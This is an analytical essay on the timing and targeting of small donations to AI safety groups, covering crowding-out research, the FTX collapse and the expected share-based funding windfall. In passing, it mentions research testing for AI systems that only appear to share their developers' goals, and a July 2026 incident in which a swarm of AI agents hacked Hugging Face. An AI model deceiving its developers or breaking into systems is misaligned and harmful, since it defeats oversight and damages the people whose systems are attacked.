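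Crowding out, where government grants lead private donors to give less, is hard to measure because the same event can increase both. A disaster, for example, makes both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross. An early paper by the economist Abigail Payne found no crowding out in the raw figures, but after she corrected for this problem, each extra dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 50 cents.

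Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, made a similar correction using tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 US charities, which mostly provided social services. They estimated that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations by $727. This happened because the charities spent $137 less on fundraising, which reduced donations by $772. If they had kept asking as before, donations would have risen by about $45. Including the savings on fundraising, a $1,000 grant left a charity $410 better off.

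The result depends partly on which charities the study included. In some versions of the analysis, donors' own reactions explain up to 30% of the crowding out. An earlier paper by Andreoni and Payne, *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?*, also found that grants led charities to cut their fundraising, by about half at arts organisations and a third at social service organisations.

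Many charities set a funding goal for the year and stop asking once they reach it, according to Andreoni, and people seldom give unless someone asks them. In one of his experiments, giving nearly doubled when Salvation Army bell ringers at both main entrances of a suburban grocery store said "Please give today" instead of saying nothing. An AI safety group that has just received $10 million could easily decide to skip its December appeal to small donors.

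Studies in other countries have found different total effects. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013), a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, found that private giving fell by close to the full amount of government grants. The fall in individual giving came entirely from fundraising events such as gala dinners, and gifts from individuals would rise with grants if fundraising stayed the same. In Britain, charities that won large National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005 did not lose other income compared with charities that applied and failed. Small charities, with incomes under £1 million a year, seemed to gain other income.

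*Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier estimates, found that an extra dollar of government support lowered donations by 64 cents on average in experiments but raised them by 6 cents in studies of real giving. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* also concludes that crowding out is usually small outside the laboratory. The 73-cent loss that Andreoni and Payne found is therefore at the high end.

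The laboratory results may still be a better guide to AI safety than to most causes. Donors in an experiment know what the recipient already has, while someone who gives to a food bank usually doesn't know whether it received a grant. Many small donors to AI safety read the same forums, know about the Windfall, and try to give where an extra dollar does the most good. This makes them more like the donors in the oldest theory than most people are, so they may cut their giving faster.

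Large private gifts are a closer comparison than government grants. The best-studied ones come from MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $19 billion in unrestricted gifts to over 2,000 organisations in five years. *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) compared 567 of these organisations with similar ones that Scott had not funded. The average gift was $8.4 million, about as much as the recipient's 2019 revenue. Within two years, the recipients had received extra donations from other people worth 64% of the gift.

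This is the opposite of withdrawal, but some of the organisations may have been about to attract more donations anyway, because Scott's team picked ones with stable finances, experienced leaders and evidence of results. Walsh's comparison is valid only if the two groups would have kept growing at the same rate without the gifts. They had grown at the same rate since 2012, which makes this more plausible.

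Recipients' own accounts support this. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed more than 700 of them in 2022, and *MacKenzie Scott seems to be really good at philanthropy* (Di Mento, 2022) reports that fears of other donors pulling back proved largely unfounded. The centre's final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), drew on answers from 813 organisations, 43% of those asked. The researchers could not check whether organisations that had trouble with the gift were less likely to answer. The centre has also received $10 million from Scott, although it paid for the study with other donors' money.

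A large gift can attract others because people take it as a sign that a wealthy donor has looked at the charity and approved of it. Huck and Rasul found in an experiment that a charity raised the most by announcing a large lead gift without using it to match other people's donations. In another, *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, a matching grant from the Gates Foundation raised more than one from an anonymous donor. A group that wins a grant from Coefficient Giving may therefore find it easier to raise money from small donors.

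These studies measure how much other people give, but they provide little evidence about how much good each later gift does. A popular charity can attract more donations while using each one less well. Walsh found signs of this. Recipients passed on 26% of their extra spending as grants, and some had never made grants before. In her model, charities do this when their own work starts to achieve less per dollar than giving money away. An AI safety group with too much money could do the same, which would limit how far the value of an extra dollar there could fall.

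The research on displacement also has a large gap. It covers how ordinary donors react to a big gift, but not how a big donor reacts to a small one, which is what a small donor needs to know.

If small donors stopped giving, the field would lose little money, because they seem to supply little of its funding. The small groups that depend on them would be hurt most.

### What happened when large funders arrived before

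Kaufman's regret about not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy did is the example closest to the choice small donors now face. Writing about the Anthropic money in 2025, he said he could see more of what was coming this time and wanted to avoid repeating the mistake.

His regret makes sense under either displacement or diminishing returns, and he did not say which he meant. If Open Philanthropy was filling a gap in 80,000 Hours' budget, his later gifts would mostly have saved Open Philanthropy money. If Open Philanthropy was giving a fixed sum, his gifts would have paid for less urgent work at a richer organisation.

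The example also benefits from hindsight. Kaufman knew by 2025 that 80,000 Hours had been good enough to attract a very large funder. In its early years he would have had to choose among many small organisations, some of which presumably closed or achieved little. To test his conclusion, someone would have to list every group a small donor could have backed early and see how each turned out. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety, or to have measured how large funders changed the role of small donors in the field.

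In early 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that AI safety groups that Good Ventures would not fund had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to get money in a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund round. If that is right, the arrival of a dominant funder lowered the value of small gifts in some parts of the field and left it high in others.

The FTX money provides a rough example of withdrawal. Bankman-Fried's fund suddenly made AI safety look much richer. One forum commenter remembers that many people who had been earning money in order to donate left their jobs to start AI safety organisations. Then FTX collapsed and the fund disappeared. The field was left with its old income and many more people seeking grants, so each grant was harder to win. The commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career choices they would not have made without the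 FTX money, though nobody has counted them. Withdrawal can therefore make small gifts more valuable if the large gifts then fail to arrive.

### Why some small gifts could keep their value

Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that it believes are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". In the worked example, this means V is two to five times M, and Good Ventures will not fill the gap.

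Coefficient gives several reasons for the estimate:

- Good Ventures declines some good opportunities. Coefficient's example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.
- Policy groups often gain from having particular donors. A group on the right benefits from right-wing funders, and one working on European policy benefits from European funders.
- Many of its best grantees want no single funder to supply most of their money. An extra dollar from someone else can therefore unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures.
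- Coefficient has blind spots. It was slow to expand its technical safety grants, for instance, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work.

It also argues that AI safety as a whole is underfunded. It put philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023 at about $9 billion to $15 billion, roughly 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. But underfunding makes both an outside donor's dollar and Good Ventures' dollar more valuable, so it can't explain why the outside donor's is worth more. If climate spending is still about the same, the gap has also narrowed, to five to eight times what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026.

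Coefficient stated its estimate as a belief and did not publish a calculation behind it. It also gains if more donors ask for its advice, although funders rarely advertise the limits of their own grants. The forum writer's figure of 1.5 to 3 times, for groups outside Good Ventures' reach, overlaps only with the lower half of Coefficient's range.

Matching could account for much of it. With a dollar-for-dollar match, d is −1, so each dollar from an outside donor produces 2V − M of value. A group 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' last grant has a ratio of 2, and one three times as good has a ratio of 5.

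Most small donors could not use Coefficient's advising service, because they give less than its $250,000 minimum. Coefficient was advising more than 20 individuals on AI safety when it made the estimate. Someone with $5,000 to give has to find opportunities herself, and many of the best ones may go to the people Coefficient advises.

The Windfall could also reduce the ratio. Anthropic's staff count as outside donors, and many will give enough to ask Coefficient for advice. If a policy group wants Good Ventures to supply no more than half its budget, a few staff members could quickly provide the other half. The group would then no longer need small donors to get the match.

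However, staff donations do not help groups that need independence from AI companies, and for some they are a problem. As a larger part of the field's money comes from Anthropic shares, money with no connection to an AI company becomes scarcer by comparison.

Suppose a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities lets donors linked to AI companies supply at most half its budget, and staff at those companies would give more if the limit allowed it. Each dollar from a small donor then lets the group accept one more from staff, so the small donor's dollar again does 2V − M of good. If the Windfall halves M while V stays the same, a later small gift to a group where V and M started out equal would do 50% more good than the same gift today.

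A group that refuses all money from AI company staff, as METR does, gets no such match, but it may still benefit indirectly. If staff pay for much of the work at other groups, Coefficient Giving and other large funders can move their own money to the groups that refuse staff money. Small gifts to those watchdogs would then be worth less.

Small donors also can't support the largest watchdogs alone. Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI is about $23 million a year, so replacing it would take about 2,300 gifts of $10,000 every year. At a group that spends $500,000 a year, 20 such gifts would cover 40% of the budget and could be its only independent income.

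### Which recipients would lose the most

The effect on a later gift depends mainly on how much of the new money the recipient will get and whether a large donor adjusts its own grant. In the table, funding triples for the first type of recipient, grows one and a half times for the second, and stays the same for the third. These growth rates are guesses. The last column uses Open Philanthropy's two values of h, 1 and 0.375, where h is how fast marginal value falls as funding rises.

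| Crowding out | Recipients | Value of a later dollar compared with one now |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Well-known research and training groups that large funders and Anthropic staff both like | 33% to 66% |
| Partial | Policy groups that want several funders, lobbying groups, watchdogs that refuse staff money | 67% to 86% |
| Little | Groups that both large funders and staff avoid, election candidates, groups that limit the share of AI company money | 100%, or more for groups with such a limit |

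Redwood Research is an example of the first type. It does technical work, it already has a very large grant, and AI companies use some of its ideas. A donor giving Redwood $10,000 should not expect to change its budget much in any year. If Coefficient Giving adjusts its grant in response, her gift in effect adds to Coefficient's spending, so she should compare it with Coefficient's weakest AI grant.

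Small gifts to lobbying groups are only partly protected from the Windfall, because staff can still give these groups shares directly. Gifts to candidates are better protected, because a small donor who can afford the maximum gift can give as much as a founder can.

Crowding out can go from weak to strong as soon as a large funder backs a new group. Kaufman's regret about 80,000 Hours is mostly about missing this moment. A small donor who knows a new group well may see the change coming before a grantmaker does.

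PauseAI US is probably the clearest case of a group with little crowding out. This doesn't make it a better choice than Redwood, because a large funder may have turned a group down for weak work, in which case V is low in any year. A donor who has looked into PauseAI US and thinks its work is good can give this year or later without worrying that Anthropic's listing will make her gift redundant.

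## What can a gift do now that it could not do later?

Money that arrives in 2028 can only go to groups that exist by then and know how to use it. Donors who favour giving early therefore have an argument besides scarcity. A gift today can help build a group that a much richer donor will later want to fund, and a gift in 2028 may come too late for that. Kaufman argued briefly in 2025 that donations were especially valuable if they helped organisations get ready to use more money.

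### From a first grant to a large one

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of deception, went through most of the steps. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds training and recruitment, describes how it started. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in machine learning, received a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to do safety research on the side. In early 2023 he paused his doctorate to join the MATS training programme, where he ran experiments, found his first colleagues, and concluded that nobody was testing for AI systems that only appear to share their developers' goals. AI safety donors then funded him to start Apollo.

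Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also says the first grant removed his worries about whether safety work was financially responsible, and that knowing someone would bet money on him encouraged him.

At an existing group, a small gift more often pays for a first hire than for the founder's time. The hire produces papers, tests or a training course, which give the group a track record. A large donor then has to notice that record. One adviser to AI company staff tells charities to become "legible" to funders, meaning that a funder can judge them by evidence it already trusts, such as a clear account of how the work will help, measured results, or an introduction from someone the funder knows.

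MATS went through the same process. Full-time Stanford students started it as a side project, and it is now one of the biggest grantees of Coefficient's capacity-building team.

The Coefficient writer admits to having partly cherry-picked these success stories, which leave out people who received similar grants and then left the field. The team's 2023 survey is somewhat better evidence. It asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers, and 60% put a programme or group that the team funded among their top four answers. University groups came first, at 25%. But the team found some respondents through the same programmes, and people may name a funder's grantees more readily when the funder is asking. The survey also can't show how many people took part in these programmes and then did something else, which a donor would need to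 know to estimate the cost of each new researcher.

### How long the steps take

The Coefficient writer says that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Apollo was founded about a year after the small grant, though Hobbhahn had already done much of a doctorate. The other times in the table are rough guesses for a new research or training group.

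| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Founder receives the gift and starts work | 1 month | 3 months |
| First hire | 2 months | 6 months |
| The hire learns the work | 1 month | 12 months |
| The group has results that a funder can judge | 4 months | 12 months |
| **Total** | **8 months** | **33 months** |
| **Ready, if the gift arrives in December 2026** | **August 2027** | **September 2029** |

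The first large grants from Anthropic staff will probably arrive between April and September 2027. A group that starts now will miss most of them, but has a better chance at grants in 2028 and later. An established group that hires a fourth or tenth employee already has results to show, and could be ready by the spring. A donor who wants to prepare the field for the earliest grants should therefore help existing groups hire, while donors planning for 2028 can fund new ones.

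Policymakers' trust takes longer to win. The 2025 post that urged AI company shareholders to sell and donate early cited the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957, which came before the sweeping Acts of 1964 and 1965, as evidence that small early victories lead to bigger ones. The example also suggests that the bigger ones can take seven years. A policy group that starts now can at least get to know the Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029, while one that starts in 2028 will miss most of it.

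AI may shorten the useful life of some training. A commenter on the Coefficient post expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and thought that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that very little of the field's good comes from research, and that more comes from helping people understand the risks. The first commenter agreed that his argument applied much less to policy and communications. A donor who shares his timeline should prefer to fund those fields, or experienced researchers who need little training.

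### Seeding or scaling

In May 2026 a writer who works on AI safety communications and policy argued on LessWrong that small donors should fund new groups. The writer expected that new large donors would at first lack the staff to create organisations, and so would choose from those that already exist. Existing large funders are reasonably good at giving a proven group its second or third large grant, but worse at judging a new one. A small donor who backs a group in its first year can therefore change which groups the large donors have to choose from. The writer wanted donors to give directly, accept failures, and give up the tax deduction where a group needs to lobby. The writer also suggested that large funders could repay the early donors to any project they later expand.

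The writer was confident that donors should front-load their giving but less sure how large the effects would be. That caution is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that such donors can have "orders of magnitude more impact" than large grantmakers, for which it gave no calculation.

The 2025 post compared an early donation to a share in a fast-growing company. A group that gets money sooner grows sooner, so it can also raise and use more money sooner. The post said that successful organisations often grow exponentially. But donors cannot pick only the successful ones in advance, and the comparison leaves out the groups that stay small or close.

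Some of the reasons for hurry no longer apply. The May post cited the November midterm elections, which took place on 3 November, so gifts can no longer help candidates in them. Its writer also thought that the politics of 2026 would shape the campaigns of 2028. Donors still have time to influence those, and the limits on gifts to candidates reset with each election. The writer also complained that good projects often waited three to six months for a decision. Coefficient Giving says it has since shortened its investigations.

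### What a $50,000 gift could be worth

Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to a new project, and this raises by three percentage points the chance that a large donor will later give it $2 million. The gift adds an expected $60,000 to the project's later funding, which is more than the gift. But the large donor would have spent the $2 million on something else, so the small donor can take credit only for the difference in value between the two uses.

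To measure this difference, we count the good a dollar does today at a solid existing group as $1. We assume that the new project, once it has grown, will also do $1 of good per dollar. By then the Windfall may have made other money less useful. Open Philanthropy's two values of h imply that if funding triples, the last dollar elsewhere will do between $0.33 and $0.66 of good. The table also includes a case in which little new money arrives and that dollar still does $0.90 of good.

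| Rise in the chance that the project absorbs $2 million | Other money does $0.90 of good per dollar | Other money does $0.66 | Other money does $0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $2,000 | $7,000 | $13,000 |
| 3 points | $6,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 points | $10,000 | $34,000 | $67,000 |
| 10 points | $20,000 | $68,000 | $134,000 |
| **Rise needed to equal $50,000** | **25 points** | **7.4 points** | **3.7 points** |

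At three points, she would have done better to give the $50,000 to the existing group in all three cases. The seed gift looks best when the most new money arrives, because the field then most needs good places to spend it, and there is little reason to prepare for the Windfall if it never reaches AI safety.

The table leaves out the work that the $50,000 itself pays for. If a new group does half as much good per dollar as an established one, that work is worth $25,000, and the required rise halves, to 3.7 points in the middle column. The project might also turn out to do more good per dollar than today's groups. If it does twice as much, a rise of about two points is enough in the middle column, even without counting the first year's work.

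The three points come from multiplying two guesses. The gift might make the project 15 points more likely to start, and perhaps one in five projects that start will go on to absorb $2 million. If only one in 20 does, the rise is 0.75 points and the gift is worth about $5,000 in the middle column. If two in five do, the gift is worth about $41,000. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for new AI safety groups, so a donor can't rule out either one in 20 or two in five.

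She can check the first guess by asking the founder what will happen without her money. If Manifund or another donor would fill the gap, her gift changes almost nothing. If the founder has raised $100,000, needs $150,000 to leave her job, and has nobody else to ask, the gift could make far more than 15 points of difference.

A $50,000 gift also supports some people for longer than others. A small grantmaker who commented on the 2025 post had given a researcher £10,000 to study for six months, and the researcher produced what was then the third most upvoted piece of research on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. Another commenter, who wanted to raise children in San Francisco, complained that many nonprofit safety jobs paid less than $120,000 a year. At that salary, $50,000 pays for five months.

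### What charities have done to prepare

Charities have reason to plan ahead. According to *the absorption problem*, a 2026 forum post, the vast majority could not credibly claim they would use much more money well and quickly. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the introduction to a July discussion with Coefficient's chief executive, also starts from the view that money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. It asks whether people in the field have become too obsessed with finding "talented operators".

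The best-documented preparation is GiveDirectly's new supply chain for the phones its recipients need. Phones for a million people would cost about $15 million, but GiveDirectly would get most of that back because it usually deducts the price from each recipient's first payment. If the donations come late, it can buy fewer phones. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic, in a story carried by KSL. But *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?* (Hughes-Smith, 2026) reports that he also worries that a flood of money could swamp his sector.

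Other people in global development see less of a problem. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending the money, including a push to develop new vaccines and get them to the world's poorest people. One of its posts argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. A vaccine programme can grow partly by buying more doses, but AI safety has few products donors can buy in bulk.

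AI safety groups have published more ordinary plans. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, said in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it would spend extra money on fellowships and events to build up research and policy work around its ideas. Longview and Coefficient Giving had already evaluated the group and were recommending it to donors, a step at which many small groups get stuck. Kairos, which runs a remote mentoring programme and supports university groups, planned several hiring rounds in 2026. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, was looking for a new chief executive.

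Funders have also prepared to give on a larger scale. In 2025 Coefficient Giving brought in an almost entirely new leadership team and launched two funds. It now encourages grantees to consider what they could do with more money, such as buying more computing power or raising salaries. A laboratory that can use more computing power can spend millions more without hiring anyone, so the shortage of capacity is less severe in technical research than in policy or training.

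Small gifts can also pay for preparation at existing groups. The adviser who recommends legibility says that growing charities often neglect finance staff, managers and ways of checking their own work because they want to keep costs down. He also says many donors are looking for groups that could use two or three times as much money next year. A few thousand dollars could help a small group write a costed plan for growing that much, and the group would lose little if the larger donations never came.

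### Groups that grow too soon

A group that hires because it expects the Windfall may have to lay people off if the money is late, as groups that relied on FTX learned. *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, a 2026 forum post, urged readers to found organisations now and withdrew earlier advice to save money and donate it later. Several commenters disagreed. One said a founder should start only once the money is in the account. Another thought new lobbying and animal welfare groups can't usually spend millions well in their first couple of years. A third had spoken to about half a dozen founders in global health and wellbeing, all short of money, and none had mentioned new interest from Anthropic staff.

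That was before the listing and in a different cause. The advice to wait for money is still sound, but it supports small early gifts, because a seed grant is money the group already has. People are left stranded when they are promised permanent jobs that depend on next year's donations. A donor can avoid this by paying for one person for a fixed term and saying plainly that there may be no second grant. Groups can also spread the risk across several funders. Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder, and he sees an outsized role for midsize donors.

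Donors who hurry can also fund bad projects. The Coefficient writer says this work can misrepresent key ideas to the public, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make the field worse. The writer still thinks the good has clearly outweighed the harm, but Coefficient funds this work and can hardly be neutral. The harm matters most in policy, where one careless group can make a legislator's staff wary of others. Someone who can spend only an evening on the decision would probably do better to give to a fund or an experienced grantmaker than to pick a new lobbying group herself.

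Large donors may also do the seeding themselves. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and always accepts applications. Coefficient also helped Redwood Research get started. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, Redwood was one of two key groups that OpenAI turned to, according to Smith. Redwood is a good example of early money being useful years later, but that money came from a large donor.

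The May writer's prediction that large funders would mostly enlarge existing groups therefore looks too strong, at least for Coefficient. Resolution had no track record when it got its $160 million, but Irving did, as did Tsimerman, the mathematician whose institute Coefficient backed within two weeks. A funder can judge a well-known founder almost as easily as a well-known group. It is most likely to miss people who are still unknown, as Hobbhahn was in 2022, and they may need only a few months' pay to show what they can do.

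The Long-Term Future Fund, which made that first grant to Hobbhahn, used to look for such people. In *a qualitative case for ltff filling critical ecosystem gaps*, one of its staff argued that the field needs a funder that can judge early-stage researchers outside the major institutions, and warned that proposed alternatives "often die quickly". That fund has closed and its successor is still new, so unknown researchers have fewer established places to apply, just as the field's total income is growing fastest. A gift of $10,000 or $50,000 is most likely to make a difference when it supports such researchers early.

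## When is it better to wait?

A donor who backs an unknown researcher this year cannot get her money back if the money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares never arrives. She may also learn something next year that would have changed her choice, or find that larger funders had already moved enough spending forward that she didn't need to hurry. AI safety groups have already had promised money fail to arrive once, in 2022.

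### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI. It had given more than 100 people budgets to spend on projects they knew about, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

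FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran the FTX Future Fund, resigned on 10 November and wrote that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Gamboa (2022), in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, reported that Bankman-Fried's fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier that year, was almost entirely gone. The FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million, less than 1% of that fortune. One of the related foundations put on hold further payments that ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024.

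Groups that had already received their FTX grants also risked losing them. Lawyers for a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts that it made before it failed, which is known as a clawback. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, paid back $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, so for two years a group could be asked to return a grant it had already spent.

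The largest remaining funder then raised its bar for grants. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paused most new commitments in AI safety, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism. In January 2023 it explained the new bar. Its staff had ranked nearly all the grants made in those areas over the previous 18 months. About 40% of the money would have qualified outright, and another 30% only under certain conditions. The best single estimate was 55%. FTX was only one of the causes. Open Philanthropy's own capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, and more people were asking for money.

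Suppose a small donor had $10,000 in March 2022. She read about the Future Fund's plans, expected AI safety groups to be well funded by 2023, and gave the whole sum at once. The same reasoning that leads donors to give early today led her to give near the peak of the funding boom.

The formula for marginal value gives a rough estimate of how much more good she could have done by waiting. If only 55% of past grants by value still qualified, the bar had risen to about 1.8 times its earlier level with an h of 1, or 1.25 times with an h of 0.375. If she had kept the $10,000 in cash and given it in 2023, it would have done as much good as $12,500 to $18,000 given in March 2022. At the lower figure, she could have lost a fifth of the money before giving it and still done as much good. With Open Philanthropy's full range of 40% to 70%, a dollar given in 2023 would have done between 1.1 and 2.5 times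 as much good as one given in March 2022.

The boom may also have made it harder to choose grant recipients well. In April 2022 a forum user complained that people who did not care about the work were applying for grants because the money was easy to get.

These estimates probably overstate her loss in AI safety, since only 15% of the Future Fund's early money went to AI. Open Philanthropy also expected its total giving in these areas to stay flat or rise after the collapse. And if the group she supported had saved part of her gift, it would have entered 2023 with cash that FTX's lawyers could not claim.

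FTX was also already funding the field, so its collapse took away income that groups were spending or counting on. Most of the Windfall has yet to arrive. If it never does, most AI safety groups will keep their current income, and a dollar next year will do about as much good as a dollar today. Apart from any return on her savings, a donor gains by waiting only if funding falls below its current level.

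The AI safety field's income has roughly tripled since last year, partly because some funders are spending faster in the expectation of money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares. If that money doesn't come, those funders will have less left to give.

### How Anthropic's shares compare

Anthropic has audited accounts and shares that anyone can buy. A charity that sells donated Anthropic shares keeps the cash even if the company later does badly. Nobody has suggested that the shares were bought with stolen customer deposits, so clawbacks like those after FTX's collapse are very unlikely. Thousands of people own the shares, so the giving would not end if one of them went broke or changed their mind, although some pledges will lapse.

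The money still depends heavily on the price of one company's stock, which has swung widely since the listing. On 24 November the stock was trading below its $83 offer price, and even then the company was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The price had recovered by the end of the month.

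Shares in SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, which make memory chips for AI, also fell on 20 November, each by more than 7%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Eight of the year's ten largest US listings were trading below their offer prices the day before Anthropic listed, with an average loss of 23%.

Early losses are a poor guide to a share's long-run returns. Facebook fell below its offer price on its second day of trading in 2012, and the fortune Moskovitz made from it later paid for most AI safety work. But if AI shares slump for years, the staff's pledges, the founders' promise, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake will all lose value. A wider fall in technology shares would also hurt Coefficient Giving, as it did in 2022.

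Before the listing, one forum commenter used the record of other companies to estimate about a 50% chance that Anthropic's stock would end up worthless, and at least 10% to 20% on an optimistic view. Another, who was about 95% sure that AI was in a bubble, pointed out that the founders and early staff would still be very rich if the company lost most of its value.

The second point matters more for small donors. An ordinary crash would make the Windfall much smaller but wouldn't end it. If Anthropic's shares fell to a third of the listing price, the staff's pledges and the company's match would still be worth about $22 billion. If a fifth of that went to AI safety, it would be $4.4 billion, more than double what funders expect to give in 2026, though it would arrive over several years.

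### When later funding is uncertain

If a donor is unsure about the Windfall, basing the decision on the average amount that could arrive makes giving now look much better than it is.

Set the field's funding today at 1, and suppose that later funding will be either 10 or 1 with equal chance. The average is 5.5. If the field were certain to receive 5.5, and if h were 1, a dollar now would do 5.5 times as much good as a later one. But the later dollar does a tenth as much good as today's if funding is 10, and just as much if funding is 1. On average it does

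0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1 = 0.55

A dollar now therefore does 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as much good as a later one. If the donor's savings earn 10% in the meantime, the later dollar does 0.605 times as much good as a dollar now, and the advantage of giving now falls to about 1.65 times. Most of the later dollar's expected good comes from the case in which the Windfall fails and money is still scarce.

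Waiting can win if funding might fall. Suppose that later funding is 10 with chance p and 0.5 otherwise. At a funding level of 0.5, a dollar does twice as much good as it does today, so the later dollar does on average

p × 1/10 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 1.9p

This is more than 1 when p is below about 0.53, so a donor whose savings earn nothing should wait if she thinks the Windfall is less than 53% likely to arrive. With a 10% return, the threshold rises to 57%.

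The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller Windfall and a milder fall. In each of the last four columns, waiting is better if the chance of the Windfall arriving is below the figure shown.

| Later funding if the Windfall arrives | Later funding if it fails | h = 1, no return | h = 1, 10% return | h = 0.375, no return | h = 0.375, 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Never | 10% | Never | 16% |
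| 3 | 1 | Never | 14% | Never | 27% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 27% | 34% | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 53% | 57% | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60% | 65% | 47% | 61% |

For a donor who thinks the Windfall is more likely than not to reach AI safety, waiting makes sense only if she expects funding to halve without it. That would be an extreme fall for the whole field. Coefficient Giving supplies about 54% of the money expected for 2026, so funding would halve if Coefficient stopped giving to AI safety altogether and nobody replaced it. But a single group can easily lose half its income if its main funder doesn't renew a grant, so a donor who cares about one such group has more reason to save some money for later.

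She should also be careful where she keeps it. Suppose her savings are in AI shares that gain 40% if the Windfall arrives and lose half their value if it fails. In the case with later funding of 10 or 0.5 and an h of 1, each dollar she invests does on average

p × 1.4 × 1/10 + (1 − p) × 0.5 × 2 = 1 − 0.86p

This is below 1 whenever the Windfall has any chance of arriving, so she should give now. If she waits, she loses half her money in the case where each dollar does twice as much good. Someone who waits as insurance against a crash should hold cash or another asset that won't fall with AI shares.

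In these calculations, a small donor never does better by splitting her gift between years, because she gives too little to change the marginal value in any of them. Some donors split their gifts anyway because they do not trust their own estimates. One forum writer, whose startup earnings are mostly in a donor-advised fund, plans to give equal amounts each year until AI transforms the world. For example, if that were equally likely to happen in five years or in ten, he would give 15% of the money in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. Under his models, a median of seven years means giving about 20% in the first year.

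### What a donor might learn by waiting

A LessWrong post urged AI company shareholders to donate early. One commenter thought it had overlooked that donors will know more in a year about which work is best, so they may regret some of the gifts they make today.

Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. They valued $1 given to their favourite cause now as highly as $1.70 given to it in a year. If the money had to go to that cause, they should wait only if they could earn more than 70% in that year. But they might find a much better cause by then, so they valued $1.40 that they could give to anything as highly as $1.70 that had to go to the old favourite. They should therefore wait if they could earn more than 40%.

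Being free to choose later makes each dollar worth about 21% more (1.70/1.40). That figure would be right for a donor with roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a cause twice as good within the year.

The effect is large at plausible rates of funding growth. The table shows the value of h above which the donor should give now, assuming her savings earn 10%.

| Growth in the field's funding over the year | Break-even h without learning | Break-even h with a 21% gain from learning |
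|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 2 times | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 3 times | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10 times | 0.04 | 0.13 |

If funding doubles, learning makes waiting slightly better at an h of 0.375, although giving now is still better at an h of 1.

Several people on LessWrong replied that donors learn mostly because somebody spends money. For example, by making grants, the Future Fund learned within four months of opening that letting outsiders choose grants took less than half as much staff time per dollar as running an open call for applications. It also learned that it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects the outsiders chose.

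But a small donor can learn from other people's spending whether or not she gives. Her $10,000 adds little to what the field learns, so the reply is much stronger for large funders than for her. It does apply to what she learns herself, because a donor who has to choose a recipient this month will probably study the options more closely than one who has put off the choice. One commenter said that the donor who regretted putting his money in a DAF might have discovered the value of political giving earlier if he had tried to find the best use for the money at the time.

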